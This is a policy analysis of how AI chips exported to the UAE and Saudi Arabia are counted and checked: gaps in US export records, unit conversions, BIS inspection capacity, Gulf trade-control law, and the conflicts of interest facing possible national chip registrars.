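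Staffing is a weaker point. Avellar and Grunewald, who want stronger export enforcement, say BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. They expect that even the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. According to ChinaTalk, Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, confirmed in a 2022 interview that the Commerce Department had only two people doing site inspections in China. Avellar and Grunewald propose giving more of the work to exporters and accredited private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. BIS also has to cover the whole world, while a Gulf registrar would only have to cover its own country.

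Even if BIS had enough inspectors, its count could replace a registry only if the host government could use it. No official has made this argument publicly. Sacks, Kratsios and Helberg all addressed American fears about China, whereas an Emirati ministry might want to know whether a tenant was training a dangerous model. A supporter could reply that friendly governments share information when it matters, which is plausible in a smuggling case but less so if the tenant is an American company that Washington wants to protect.

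### Displacement: why a Gulf state might never build a registry

A company that needs American chips will put American officials first. As Helberg described it, G42's monitoring system serves policymakers in Washington. Just Security reports that Emirati officials have promised G42 will become a US company with mostly American owners, which would increase US oversight. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended a similar approach for companies singled out for large shipments. It preferred joint ventures between American companies, or subsidiaries of the big US firms, so that a US company would be "ultimately on the hook". It acknowledged that this would not settle which country has ultimate authority.

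But companies can answer to more than one government. A foreign bank in Dubai reports to both its home regulator and an Emirati one, and once a company has collected the data, sending it to a second regulator takes little extra work. American oversight would not stop the UAE from demanding its own report from companies, but it would not create a law requiring one, and such a law is why the bank files its second report.

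Expertise may also build up outside the host government. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposals, chipmakers would run the servers that locate chips, BIS would run the database, and BIS-accredited auditors could do inspections, so the host government's staff would learn little. The UAE may find it harder than Saudi Arabia to get that expertise in other ways. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over 50% in Saudi Arabia, and expects the Iran war to make foreign specialists harder to attract.

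These figures probably overstate the problem, because a registry needs careful inspectors and record-keepers more than it needs AI researchers. Engineers who label servers and maintain asset lists already work in the Gulf, and a ministry could hire some of them.

The burden of running a national registry is a better reason to expect US conditions to displace it. A finance ministry will ask what it would gain from a second count, which will not speed up the next shipment if Washington already seems satisfied. The government would have to pay staff and handle disputes with American tenants. The registry would also create a list of targets in wartime, and Iran has already attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

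The penalties BIS has threatened under its remote-access rule give Gulf governments a reason to record who rents the chips. But a government might decide that written assurances from G42 are enough.

Gulf leaders have also seen that commercial ties to the United States persuade Washington. In the July Federal Register notice, BIS called the UAE the largest US trading partner in the Middle East and valued its direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. ChinaTalk had put the existing stock at only $38 billion a year earlier, so BIS may have been counting pledges. BIS also required G42 to become a US company or reapply to keep its approval beyond April, and did not offer passing an audit as an alternative.

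According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly authorised the earlier sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in exchange for the July rule. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2025) that Saudi Arabia had lobbied consistently to get off the list of restricted countries. A government that wanted more chips would reasonably conclude that it should spend its money on investment and diplomacy rather than on inspectors.

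The best evidence against this is that BIS also praised the UAE's controls on importing, exporting and transshipping sensitive goods. BIS therefore gave some weight to good administration by the host state, and it might give weight to a registry too. But BIS was describing trade controls, and it set no standard for counting chips already in the country.

It is hard to prove that US reporting requirements displace national registries, because a Gulf state without a registry might never have built one anyway. The July rule offers a rough test, since it probably ended formal reporting on G42's chips, while Humain's reporting probably continues. If US requirements do displace national registries, the UAE should now be more likely than Saudi Arabia to start one. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and a return to licensing in April would spoil the test.

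### First stage: turning export records into a registry

To report to the US government, an operator has to know which chips it has, where they are and who rents them. Once the operator has this information in one system, a ministry could require a copy by law and send inspectors to check it.

Countries have good reason to start tracking chips early. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: watching known facilities, tracking new chips into them, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute. A country that tracks every new chip from the factory has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins.

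The Gulf's stocks of AI chips are still small compared with its plans. Just Security reports that G42 had received only a first batch before July, and that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. A registrar starting now could check these chips while the paperwork is recent. Waiting would be risky, because missing chips are hard to detect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that AI chips are not radioactive, so border detectors cannot pick them up as they do nuclear material.

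Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI treaties and found a registry of chip locations in seven. Only two of those seven also include export controls on AI chips, as does the one proposal without a registry. The other five proposals with a registry therefore do not depend on export controls to get it started.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is the closest published version of the first-stage argument. It proposes that the United States and its allies give each advanced chip a unique ID and record its transfers and owners from manufacture to destruction. The registry would at first help them stop diversion and preserve their own leverage, and would later support the safeguards of an international AI agency. The paper also suggests that these states share limited, aggregated information about the data centres and cloud jobs in their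 own jurisdictions, which is the closest it comes to proposing a host-state record. It does not explain how a Gulf government would take over a registry designed to control its chip purchases.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of chips and their owners. Ideally it would include re-exports, but they warn that this would need cooperation from re-exporters and foreign governments. They also see export enforcement as a chance to test methods for future AI agreements. This supports the idea of a first stage, but they envision an international agreement as the later stage rather than a national registry.

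Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how officials could start counting chips. They would establish where the chips are at one point in time, either from self-reports and inspections or by monitoring factories, and then track them with cameras or location checks. Inspections could start immediately, while location checks built into chips would probably need better protection against tampering. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls make verification easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries. Large exports to the Gulf make it harder, because two more governments would have to take part.

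A Gulf registrar building a registry for a treaty could reuse the American inventory but would need stricter rules for changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty whose registry would list each covered chip's location, type, connections and, where available, serial number. Governments would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, and treat broken chips as working until an international body had arranged to certify their destruction. By contrast, the US rules of January 2025 would have collected most information on transfers and failures afterwards, through half-yearly reports.

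The files on customers and use may be more useful to a host government than the inventory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that verifiers compare a cluster's total compute with its declared uses to rule out a large secret training run. An inspector could do much the same with G42's logs, but not with a list of serial numbers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) likewise combines customer checks for cloud access with component tracking and data-centre audits, in a system modelled on the IAEA.

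US conditions may have contributed less to these records than the first-stage argument assumes. Operators need an inventory anyway, so US reporting mainly adds customer files, a common format and outside checks, and G42's formal duty to provide these has probably lapsed. Supporters could reply that a company keeps a working system after the duty ends, particularly if it may need a new approval in April. However, the quality of the files will probably decline if nobody reads them.

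A larger difficulty is that the export process does not require the host government to pass a law, though it might pass one as part of a bargain. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips after a foreign company has bought them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because officials would need company records and possibly site visits. A Gulf government could offer that cooperation in return for a copy of the data.

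The United States could also make the copy part of its standard terms. In the Middle East Institute memo, Soliman describes the Gulf approvals as a blueprint that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow. If the blueprint required each host government to receive a copy of the operator's reports, governments would get data they could use to build a registry as part of the chip deal, though Soliman does not propose this. The treaty papers are of limited help in judging whether governments would agree. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems.

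### The case for tighter American control

Many critics in Congress and at think tanks want stronger US control rather than a registry kept by the host country. Senate Banking Democrats cite reports that US intelligence caught G42 providing American technology that helped China improve its missiles. Egan supports some partnerships with the Gulf but feared that Washington would make short-term deals "signing away any restrictions on chips". In August, Just Security warned that the limits on Chinese remote access had lapsed along with the UAE licences. The November rule has since restored a limit for large Chinese customers.

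In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. ChinaTalk could accept Gulf data centres if Americans controlled and monitored them at least as tightly as data centres in the United States. These critics' case is consistent, because if the risk is that a Gulf state or its companies will give China access, a record kept by that state will not reassure policymakers in Washington.

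Some of their remedies could still help a host country's registry. Location checks built into chips would produce data that a Gulf regulator could ask to see. But if Americans operated the data centres, the host might have less information than it does now.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to four questions, and evidence can help with all of them.

- Coverage: how many of the chips and users in the Gulf would the US records miss? A government cannot get a national total by relying on an incomplete file or by copying it.
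- Independence: who can check the operators without a stake in the result? Gulf states own or back the main local companies, while Washington has American tenants to protect and an ally to keep.
- Access: can a Gulf regulator see the operators' reports and demand corrections? If it can't, the American system cannot grow into a national registry.
- Precedent: have a supplier's accounting rules led buyers to build national systems before? Nuclear exports offer the closest comparison, because supplier states attached conditions to reactors and fuel long before anyone did so for AI chips.

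## Which chips and users the US record would miss

Combs reported that the "total transparency" promised by Jacob Helberg of the State Department covers only the clusters that G42 uses and owns in the UAE. Even if G42's monitoring system works perfectly, it leaves out Microsoft's chips in the UAE and every chip in Saudi Arabia, so a US record can be accurate about G42 and still give a poor national total.

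### Six stocks of chips

How much US officials know about a chip in the Gulf depends on how it arrived and who holds it.

| Stock | What US officials learn at export | What they learn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chips under licences with reporting duties, probably including Humain's | Seller, buyer, quantity and stated use | Whatever the unpublished conditions require |
| Chips that G42 and Emirati government agencies buy without a licence | An export filing at most, if the chips leave from the United States | Whatever the buyer chooses to share |
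| Chips that US cloud companies bring in without a licence | The same | Whatever BIS asks the companies for |
| Chips imported before the licence rules | An export filing at most | Applications to resell or move them, where the rules require permission |
| Chips outside US jurisdiction, mostly Chinese-made | Nothing | Nothing, apart from intelligence |
| Smuggled chips, and chips sold without a necessary licence | A false filing or none | What investigators find or sellers confess |

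The first stock may be smaller than BIS intended. In November 2026 BIS deleted the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which had been its legal basis for requiring licences for the most powerful chips in the UAE. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS restored the earlier requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five other countries. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so Humain still needs licences. The UAE left D:4 in July and is not one of the five. BIS described the new requirements as additional to the "current" ones, so it probably meant to keep requiring licences for Emirati buyers that are not on its approved list. But if the amended text does not name the UAE, an Emirati bank could now buy GB300s without a licence.

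American cloud companies may hold the largest stock of chips. Under the reported plan of May 2025, four-fifths of the UAE's chips would go to companies other than G42, and the July 2026 rule lets the main American ones obtain chips without a licence and does not require them to report what they hold. In the five countries BIS added in November, American companies' licence-free access depends on reports of the shipments. BIS may therefore have a better record of an American company's new chips in Malaysia than in Abu Dhabi.

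The older stock dates from before 17 November 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) chip rule took effect. Before then, Gulf buyers could import AI chips without accepting any conditions, except for some Nvidia chips that had needed licences since August. Operators will retire most of these chips over the next few years, so this gap should close by itself.

Few advanced chips fall outside US jurisdiction, because it covers foreign-made chips that rely on American technology. But G42's and Humain's promises about Chinese equipment do not bind other companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

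The US record may miss some chips because exporters mistakenly shipped them without a required licence. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied. According to an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, this confusion may have led to accidental violations. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered buyers still applied and pointed exporters to its procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using their chips "until further notice". BIS may therefore learn about some of these chips only if a seller discloses the violation.

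The US record would also miss some users. Helberg's promise does not cover companies that rent chips from Microsoft or Oracle in Abu Dhabi. Remote use by Chinese companies requires a licence only above a threshold, so BIS receives no application naming the customer when use falls below it.

### An invented balance

The figures in this example are invented. A Gulf state has 20,000 AI chips at the start of the year. During the year, a local company receives 35,000 under a licence that requires reporting, American companies bring in 40,000 without licences, and another firm buys 5,000 non-US chips. Operators retire 1,500.

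20,000 + 35,000 + 40,000 + 5,000 − 1,500 = 98,500

Inspectors then count every chip in the country and find 98,300, so 200 are missing.

A US official with only the licence reports can account for 35,000 of the 100,000 chips that were in the country at some point in the year. The official cannot calculate the 98,500 figure, so would not notice the shortage. Even if someone else pointed it out, the reports would not show whether the 200 missing chips were among the 35,000. Checking the 35,000 serial numbers on site would settle that, but if all of those chips were there, the official would have no list of the other chips to use in identifying the missing ones.

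Export filings would show some of the 40,000 chips arriving, but not the full opening stock, the non-US chips or the chips taken out of service.

A national registrar with all five figures could still misread the 200-chip gap. If the opening stock came from old invoices, a 1% error in it would explain the whole gap. Operators might also have scrapped 1,700 chips but recorded only 1,500. Smuggled chips would hide losses, because inspectors would count them in the data centres even though they aren't in the records. If the count included 100 smuggled chips, 300 recorded chips would be missing rather than 200. The registrar can tell these cases apart only by matching serial numbers.

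### What counts as one chip

The balance works only if everyone counts the same unit. Nvidia's GB300 module has one general-purpose processor and two graphics processors, which do most of the AI calculations, but people often use "GB300" to mean a single graphics processor. The Commerce Department approved "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)" for each company. That limit is 35,000 graphics processors if "chips" means individual graphics processors, or 70,000 if "GB300s" means modules.

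Adding Microsoft's A100 equivalents to these chips requires a conversion rate, and more than one is reasonable. One of the GB300's graphics processors is roughly 8 times as fast as an A100 with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. It is roughly 12 times as powerful by total processing performance (TPP), the unit in BIS's rules, because its TPP is highest with 4-bit numbers.

| Meaning of "35,000 GB300s" | Graphics processors | Racks of 72 | A100 equivalents at 8 each | A100 equivalents at 12 each |
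|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 graphics processors | 35,000 | 486 | 280,000 | 420,000 |
| 35,000 modules | 70,000 | 972 | 560,000 | 840,000 |

The highest total is three times the lowest. The word "equivalent" adds uncertainty, because a company could use its allowance on other chip models. Even on the smaller reading, 35,000 GB300s would equal between 90,000 and 130,000 of Nvidia's older H200s.

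Microsoft's licence of September 2025 allowed at most about a fifth as many chips as G42's, although its figure of 60,400 is larger than G42's 35,000, because the two figures use different units. Microsoft's is in A100 equivalents, and at the rates above it comes to between 5,000 and 7,600 of the GB300's graphics processors. Microsoft's earlier stock of 21,500 A100 equivalents is a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. An H100 counts as about three A100s, so the number of physical chips could be from about 7,000 to 21,500.

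BIS's November rule adds another total to reconcile, the compute supplied to Chinese companies. Its threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 200 of the GB300's graphics processors. The 200 missing chips in the invented example are only 0.2% of the national stock, but if they were GB300 processors, they would provide about as much compute as BIS considers significant.

A registry could avoid most of these problems by listing each physical processor with its model and serial number. Officials can calculate A100 equivalents or TPP from this list at any time, but they couldn't reconstruct the list if the registry recorded only a total in equivalents.

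### How BIS checks goods abroad

BIS compares its files with the actual goods through end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined the controls on Russia and Belarus, describes the procedure. A specialist looks through shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for a risky shipment, then notifies the foreign government or the company that a check is coming. An officer visits to see whether the goods are there and in proper use, and recommends one of three ratings:

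- favourable, if the user is complying with the licence and the export rules
- unfavourable, if there are signs of a violation
- unverified, if the officer could not complete the check.

A supervisor in the United States decides the final rating. After an unfavourable or unverified result, specialists are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list.

BIS can check unlicensed exports too, including G42's new chips, but finding out about them is difficult because US export records miss servers shipped straight from Taiwan. The auditors found that specialists already relied on manual methods and spreadsheets to search millions of records, which a senior BIS official compared to looking for a needle in a haystack.

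Advance notice weakens any check for missing chips. The men in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to set out dummy servers before an inspection. But notice can also help the host state, because if BIS tells the Emirati government about a visit beforehand, a ministry could ask to send its own inspector along.

BIS has not published results of end-use checks for AI chips or for the UAE. Worldwide, it made 1,509 checks on all kinds of goods in 2023, up from 1,033 in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2025). The 2023 total was about one check for every 25 licence applications BIS processed that year.

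The Russia audit gives the most detailed results. Of 676 checks linked to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Almost a fifth therefore had an unsatisfactory result, which BIS cites as evidence that its checks work. But specialists had looked for shipments at risk of reaching Russia, so the share is a poor guide to what officers would find at G42 or Humain.

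The auditors reviewed 157 of these checks and found that 111 had no supporting documents in BIS's central system. For seven of them, specialists could not find any documents, not even the report of the visit.

Another audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), found that BIS had lost track of some checks on shipments to China and Hong Kong. Of 642 such checks over five years, BIS had left 99 open, including 23 that nobody had carried out. BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors, partly because the computer system cannot send reminders about overdue checks. China worries US officials most, so there is little reason to assume that BIS keeps better track of checks in the Gulf.

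Both audits stress that BIS checks less than 1% of exported items. BIS objects that most American exports, such as farm products, are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The percentage is also a poor guide to the Gulf, where operators keep thousands of chips in one building. A single visit to G42 could cover a large part of the UAE's chips if the officer had a full list of serial numbers. The lack of such a list is probably a bigger problem in the Gulf than the small number of visits.

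### BIS staff and files

In the July Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it has "an Export Control Officer presence" in the UAE, but not how many officers are there or how often anyone visits data centres. These officers work from US embassies and consulates, often covering a whole region. An archived, undated BIS web page puts the number of officers at seven and says several had regional duties, which extended their work to 43 countries.

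BIS now has more staff overseas. It told the inspector general that it had 11 officers and one analyst abroad during the period of the Russia audit. Axios (2025) reported that it had 12 officers in June 2025 and wanted 30. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that 25 enforcement officials worked overseas. That figure may include staff other than export control officers, so the number of people doing checks may not have doubled in a year.

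Kessler testified on 14 July, the day the rule on licence-free chips for G42 appeared in the Federal Register. He said enforcement resources were "spread too thin" and that officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for money to raise the enforcement staff from 299 positions to 669, with 65 officials overseas. Even if Congress agrees, BIS will need time to hire and train the new staff. GAO found that 52 of BIS's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024.

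Inspectors work from licensing records that GAO describes as spread over several computer systems, a problem that hiring more inspectors would not fix. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, while the Departments of Defense, Energy and State review them in a classified system. BIS keeps background reports on foreign companies on a separate classified site, which only a limited number of Defense and Energy staff can open. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know such a report exists.

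Defense officials also said that BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on them. BIS acknowledged doing this for five, saying it considered the conditions redundant or irrelevant to the sale. It told GAO that it had agreed in 2023 to discuss such cases with the other departments instead. No public evidence suggests that BIS removed reporting duties from the licences for G42 or Humain. But a department can wrongly believe that a licence contains a condition, and publishing the terms would make that mistake easier to catch.

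### Diversion cases

No known US prosecution over AI chips involves diversion through the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The case Kessler described to Congress, a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers, ran through Southeast Asia.

Diversion through the Gulf is suspected but unproven. Reports cited by Senate Banking Democrats allege that G42 passed American technology to China, but those are claims about intelligence findings that no court has tested. Democratic lawmakers wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove that "significant concerns" remained about whether G42 and other Emirati companies had adequate safeguards against diversion to China, but the letter does not establish that any chips went there. BIS acknowledged in the July notice that smuggling networks might try to exploit the UAE's new status and excellent transport links.

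The lack of cases is only mild evidence that few chips have been diverted. G42's first batch under the 2025 approval had arrived only by May 2026, which left little time to divert it. Cases also usually take four to five years to investigate and close, according to the inspector general's Russia audit, so a diversion in 2026 might not become public until about 2030.

### War damage

The war with Iran damaged data centres in the region, but no public count exists of the AI chips lost. Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Amazon announced in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (Hindustan Times, 2026)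 also described the sites as still offline that month. Much of the lost equipment may have been ordinary servers and storage.

There is no public evidence that the war prevented BIS from inspecting data centres, but BIS does not publish its visits to the UAE, so outsiders would not see a gap in inspections.

Destroyed chips are difficult to account for even when everyone is honest, because a burnt circuit board may have no readable serial number. A dishonest operator could sell chips and then report them as destroyed. If a strike hit a hall with 2,000 chips and the operator could produce the remains of only 1,700, the other 300 might have burned up or been moved to another country. Amazon can import chips into the UAE without a licence, and no public rule requires it to tell BIS which ones it has written off. An inspector would need to reach the site before crews cleared the wreckage, and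 local officials could usually get there sooner than anyone from BIS.

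## Who could keep an independent record of Gulf chips

The UAE already has an office with most of the legal powers a chip registrar would need, but those powers apply only to goods on a control list that does not name AI chips. Saudi Arabia has proposed a law that would place some data centres under foreign law, which could make a registry harder to run. In both countries, the people who oversee the regulators are close to those who run the country's main AI company.

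### The UAE's trade-control office

The Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation (EOCN) issues permits for trade in sensitive goods. Its powers come from the UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (43) of 2021 on the Goods Subject to Non-Proliferation* (2021), which also applies in the free zones. A company needs a permit to import or export listed goods, and another to transfer them to anyone else.

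The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (97) of 2024* sets out the detailed rules. A permit lasts at most 60 days, but its holder must keep records for five years after it expires and produce them whenever the office asks. The inspection rules seem designed for shipping containers, since officers must photograph the container's lock number. But officers can also enter a facility, demand documents from its manager and test the goods.

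| What a registrar needs | What the law gives the office | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of chips | Import permits for listed goods, and records on demand | Unlisted chips, and chips that arrived before listing |
| Changes | A new permit before a permit holder hands goods to someone else | Failures, scrapping and probably moves between a company's own sites |
| Inspections | Power to enter, check documents and test goods | A duty to count regularly |
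| Penalties | Fines, prison, confiscation and closure | Fines large enough to worry a major buyer |

A company can be fined up to 2 million dirhams, or about $545,000. CEO Insights India's *U.S. Authorises Export of Advanced Semiconductors to Saudi and UAE* values 35,000 Blackwell chips at around $1 billion, so the maximum fine equals the value of about 19 chips. A court can also confiscate the goods or close the company. Either penalty would certainly matter to G42, but a court is unlikely to close a national champion over a gap in its records.

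The biggest weakness is that the UAE's control list, the Cabinet's *Schedule of Goods Subject to Control and Non-Proliferation* (2025), has no equivalent of the US entries for advanced AI chips. The closest entry covers computers above 29 "weighted teraflops". A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second, and the entry counts only calculations with 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise simulations, while AI work mostly uses much shorter numbers.

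Nvidia rates a rack of 72 GB300s at 100 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic. The list multiplies the speed of processors like these by 0.9:

whole rack: 100 × 0.9 = 90 weighted teraflops

one chip: 90 ÷ 72 = 1.25 weighted teraflops

A full rack is therefore well over the limit and probably needs an import permit. A server with fewer than 24 linked chips would not cross the limit, so it might not need one. A server with eight of Nvidia's older H100s would cross it easily, because H100s are much faster at 64-bit arithmetic. A registrar relying on this entry could have a better record of old AI chips than of new ones.

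The list also includes "neural network integrated circuits" without defining them. The drafters probably meant something other than AI chips, although the phrase sounds like it describes them, because a related entry defines "neural computers" as devices that mimic neurons.

The government could quickly add AI chips to the list, because the UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (156) of 2025* lets the foreign minister add goods without a new law. The list already has a category for goods that the UAE controls on its own initiative, mostly armoured vehicles, and AI chips could go there.

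Adding AI chips would give the office a record of new arrivals but not of chips already in the country. The law regulates trade across the border and what permit holders do with their goods. A company that imported chips without needing a permit would have no clear duty to declare them. The UAE would probably need another law or regulation to make every operator report the chips it already has.

The EOCN is still the most obvious registrar among existing bodies. According to the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*, it handles permits for all controlled goods except nuclear and military items. Customs officers see shipments first, but ordinary tariff codes do not separate AI servers from other computers, so importers would also have to declare models and serial numbers. The telecoms regulator and the Cyber Security Council deal with networks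 and their security. Either could help check a data centre's logs but would probably need a new mandate to count its processors.

### Saudi Arabia and data centres under foreign law

In Saudi Arabia, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST) would be a natural registrar because it regulates cloud companies, which will hold many of the chips. It can probably already ask them for information. A registry would also need rules that explicitly require companies to report each chip, allow the CST to enter data centres and penalise false reports.

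The Saudi Data and AI Authority deals more with data than with hardware. It oversees the personal data law and issues non-binding guidance on generative AI. Like their Emirati counterparts, Saudi customs officers see the servers arrive, but to record the chips they would need importers to declare more than a tariff code.

In April 2025 CST published a draft Global AI Hub Law that could limit what any of these bodies learns. The law firm CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) explains that the draft would create "data embassies", which are data centres, or marked-off parts of them, where foreign law applies. It proposes three kinds:

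- In a Private Hub, a foreign government would host its own data under its own law, and its staff would have immunities like those of diplomats.
- In an Extended Hub, an operator would host data and services under the foreign country's law.
- In a Virtual Hub, a Saudi-registered provider would host customers' data under the law of the customers' home country.

A Saudi inspector would presumably need the foreign government's consent to enter a Private Hub. Extended Hubs could leave a larger gap in a national total. If xAI's planned site became an Extended Hub under US law, a Saudi order to list its chips, perhaps 250,000 of them, might have no legal force there. Chips in Virtual Hubs should be easier to count, because the provider would be a Saudi company that needed Saudi approval. But foreign law would govern the customers' data, possibly including the records of what they ran on the chips.

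The Saudi government could avoid most of this by making a chip inventory a term of each agreement or approval. CMS does not mention such a term in the draft. To protect national security, the Council of Ministers could end an agreement, but that would be an extreme response to a few hundred missing chips.

The draft has no legal effect yet. CMS's later guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, describes it as not enacted. The government also has yet to choose the authority that would run the system, so it has time to add a reporting duty.

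### Regulators and the companies they would check

The UAE's *Cabinet Resolution No. (15) of 2022* calls the EOCN "independent" but attaches it to the Foreign Ministry. Its funding comes from the ministry's budget, its own fees, and grants from the Ministry of Presidential Affairs. The foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, is a brother of the president and of Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser and chairman of G42.

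An EOCN inspector who found chips missing at G42 would therefore be in a difficult position. The trade law treats illegal dealing in listed goods as a crime against the security of the state, and the inspector might have to accuse a company whose chairman advises the president on national security. Another government would have good reason to wonder whether the EOCN would overlook the missing chips, though none of this proves that it would.

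Saudi Arabia has a similar problem. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain and became Humain's chairman at its launch. Any ministry that audited the company would be checking the work of its own head of government.

American tenants such as Microsoft and OpenAI worry instead that a full registry would reveal how many chips they have in Abu Dhabi, and perhaps which customers use them. G42 competes with some of these tenants, so they would want proof that the registrar could not pass their data to G42's chairman.

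A credible registry would need a head with a fixed term, whom ministers could not dismiss over an unwelcome finding. Its staff should hold no jobs at or shares in G42, MGX or Humain, and the law should forbid them to share tenants' data with those companies. An annual fee on each chip could replace government grants. If the fee were $20, 100,000 chips would bring in $2 million.

Even these rules might not be enough in a state where a few members of one family hold many senior posts. An outside auditor who chose which serial numbers to check and published the number of discrepancies would probably do more for the registry's credibility than reorganising it would.

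### American interests

US officials are not neutral record-keepers either. The United States supplies the chips, relies on the UAE as a military partner and competes with other countries to build AI infrastructure. An official who reported that G42 could not account for its chips might jeopardize the Emirati investments that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) cited when it announced the July rule.

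Giving the job to an American company would not solve the problem either. The Next Web reports that Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42 gave it both the right to audit G42's use of Microsoft technology and a seat on G42's board. The board seat adds to the conflict of interest Microsoft already has as an investor in G42.

The most serious charges concern Sheikh Tahnoon's reported investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. Senate Banking Democrats, led by Elizabeth Warren, cite reports that he bought a 49% stake. The Trump family's companies reportedly received at least $187 million up front, and at least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a World Liberty co-founder who became the president's Middle East envoy. G42's chief executive and its general counsel then joined World Liberty's board.

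The Democrats also point to a May 2025 deal in which MGX invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, paying in a digital currency issued by World Liberty. They describe MGX as owned and controlled by Tahnoon. Citing Bloomberg, they say that a 4% return on the money behind that currency would earn $80 million a year, and that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of it. They count ten later decisions that benefited the UAE, including the chip approval for G42, and argue that these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

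When Democrats raised the World Liberty purchase at a congressional hearing in February 2026, Jacob Helberg of the State Department rejected the implication. He said it wrongly assumed that the UAE had received technology it could not otherwise have had, because the United States wants to export AI chips. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge after thorough due diligence, G42 had cut its ties to China. The Next Web notes that nobody has found that any party acted improperly.

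Helberg's defence also points to a conflict of interest that neither side disputes. The US government checks what happens to the chips, but it also wants American companies to sell more of them.

### Who may see the reports

US law keeps much of the record secret. Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, licences and the reports companies must file, unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. It also covers requests for advisory opinions, which G42 would use to stay on the list of approved recipients after April 2027.

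This secrecy protects companies' commercial plans, and a national registry would need similar protection. The secrecy restricts what the department may publish, but does not itself prevent G42 from giving its own inventory to an Emirati ministry. An unpublished licence condition might prevent that, although there is no public evidence of one.

It is also unclear whether host regulators receive the reports. According to the State Department's account of the March 2026 meeting, reproduced by UAE Preferred, the governments will hold technical exchanges, with more detail about G42's common operating picture. Emirati officials may therefore learn how the system works, but the account includes no commitment to give them the data. It also records their wish to preserve the UAE's "sovereign decision-making", which would be hard if only the US government could see where the chips were.

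Emirati law may give the UAE more control over this information than either government has mentioned. The 2021 trade law requires a permit to share "any document" related to listed goods. It makes an exception for helping a foreign government investigate or prosecute a crime on its own territory, but the EOCN must approve the help and the foreign government must accept conditions. Routine reports to BIS would not fit this exception.

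If a rack of GB300s counts as a listed computer, G42 may need a permit to send American officials a list of its chips. The drafters may have been thinking of technical documents, and no public evidence shows that the EOCN applies the law to chip inventories. But on a plain reading, the EOCN could ask what G42 was sending abroad. The Cabinet could also amend the permit rules so that the EOCN received a copy of every report, which would give the UAE the start of a registry without having to ask the US for anything.

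### What another country would need

A third country might have to rely on these records if it joined an agreement limiting large training runs. Suppose Japan agreed to limit its own training on condition that the UAE did the same. Japan would need to know how many chips were in Abu Dhabi, but would have no access to G42's reports and little leverage over the company.

Japan could not simply adopt the US government's judgement, because BIS trusts named recipients in the UAE rather than the national system, as Squire Patton Boggs stresses. A country with less information than the US has little reason to trust that system more than BIS does.

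Two separate records would be much more useful than one. Chipmakers and exporters could list the serial numbers they had shipped to the UAE, while an Emirati registrar listed those its inspectors had found. A comparison of the lists would show which chips were missing from one of them, and could even suggest how many were missing from both:

estimated total = chips on list A × chips on list B ÷ chips on both

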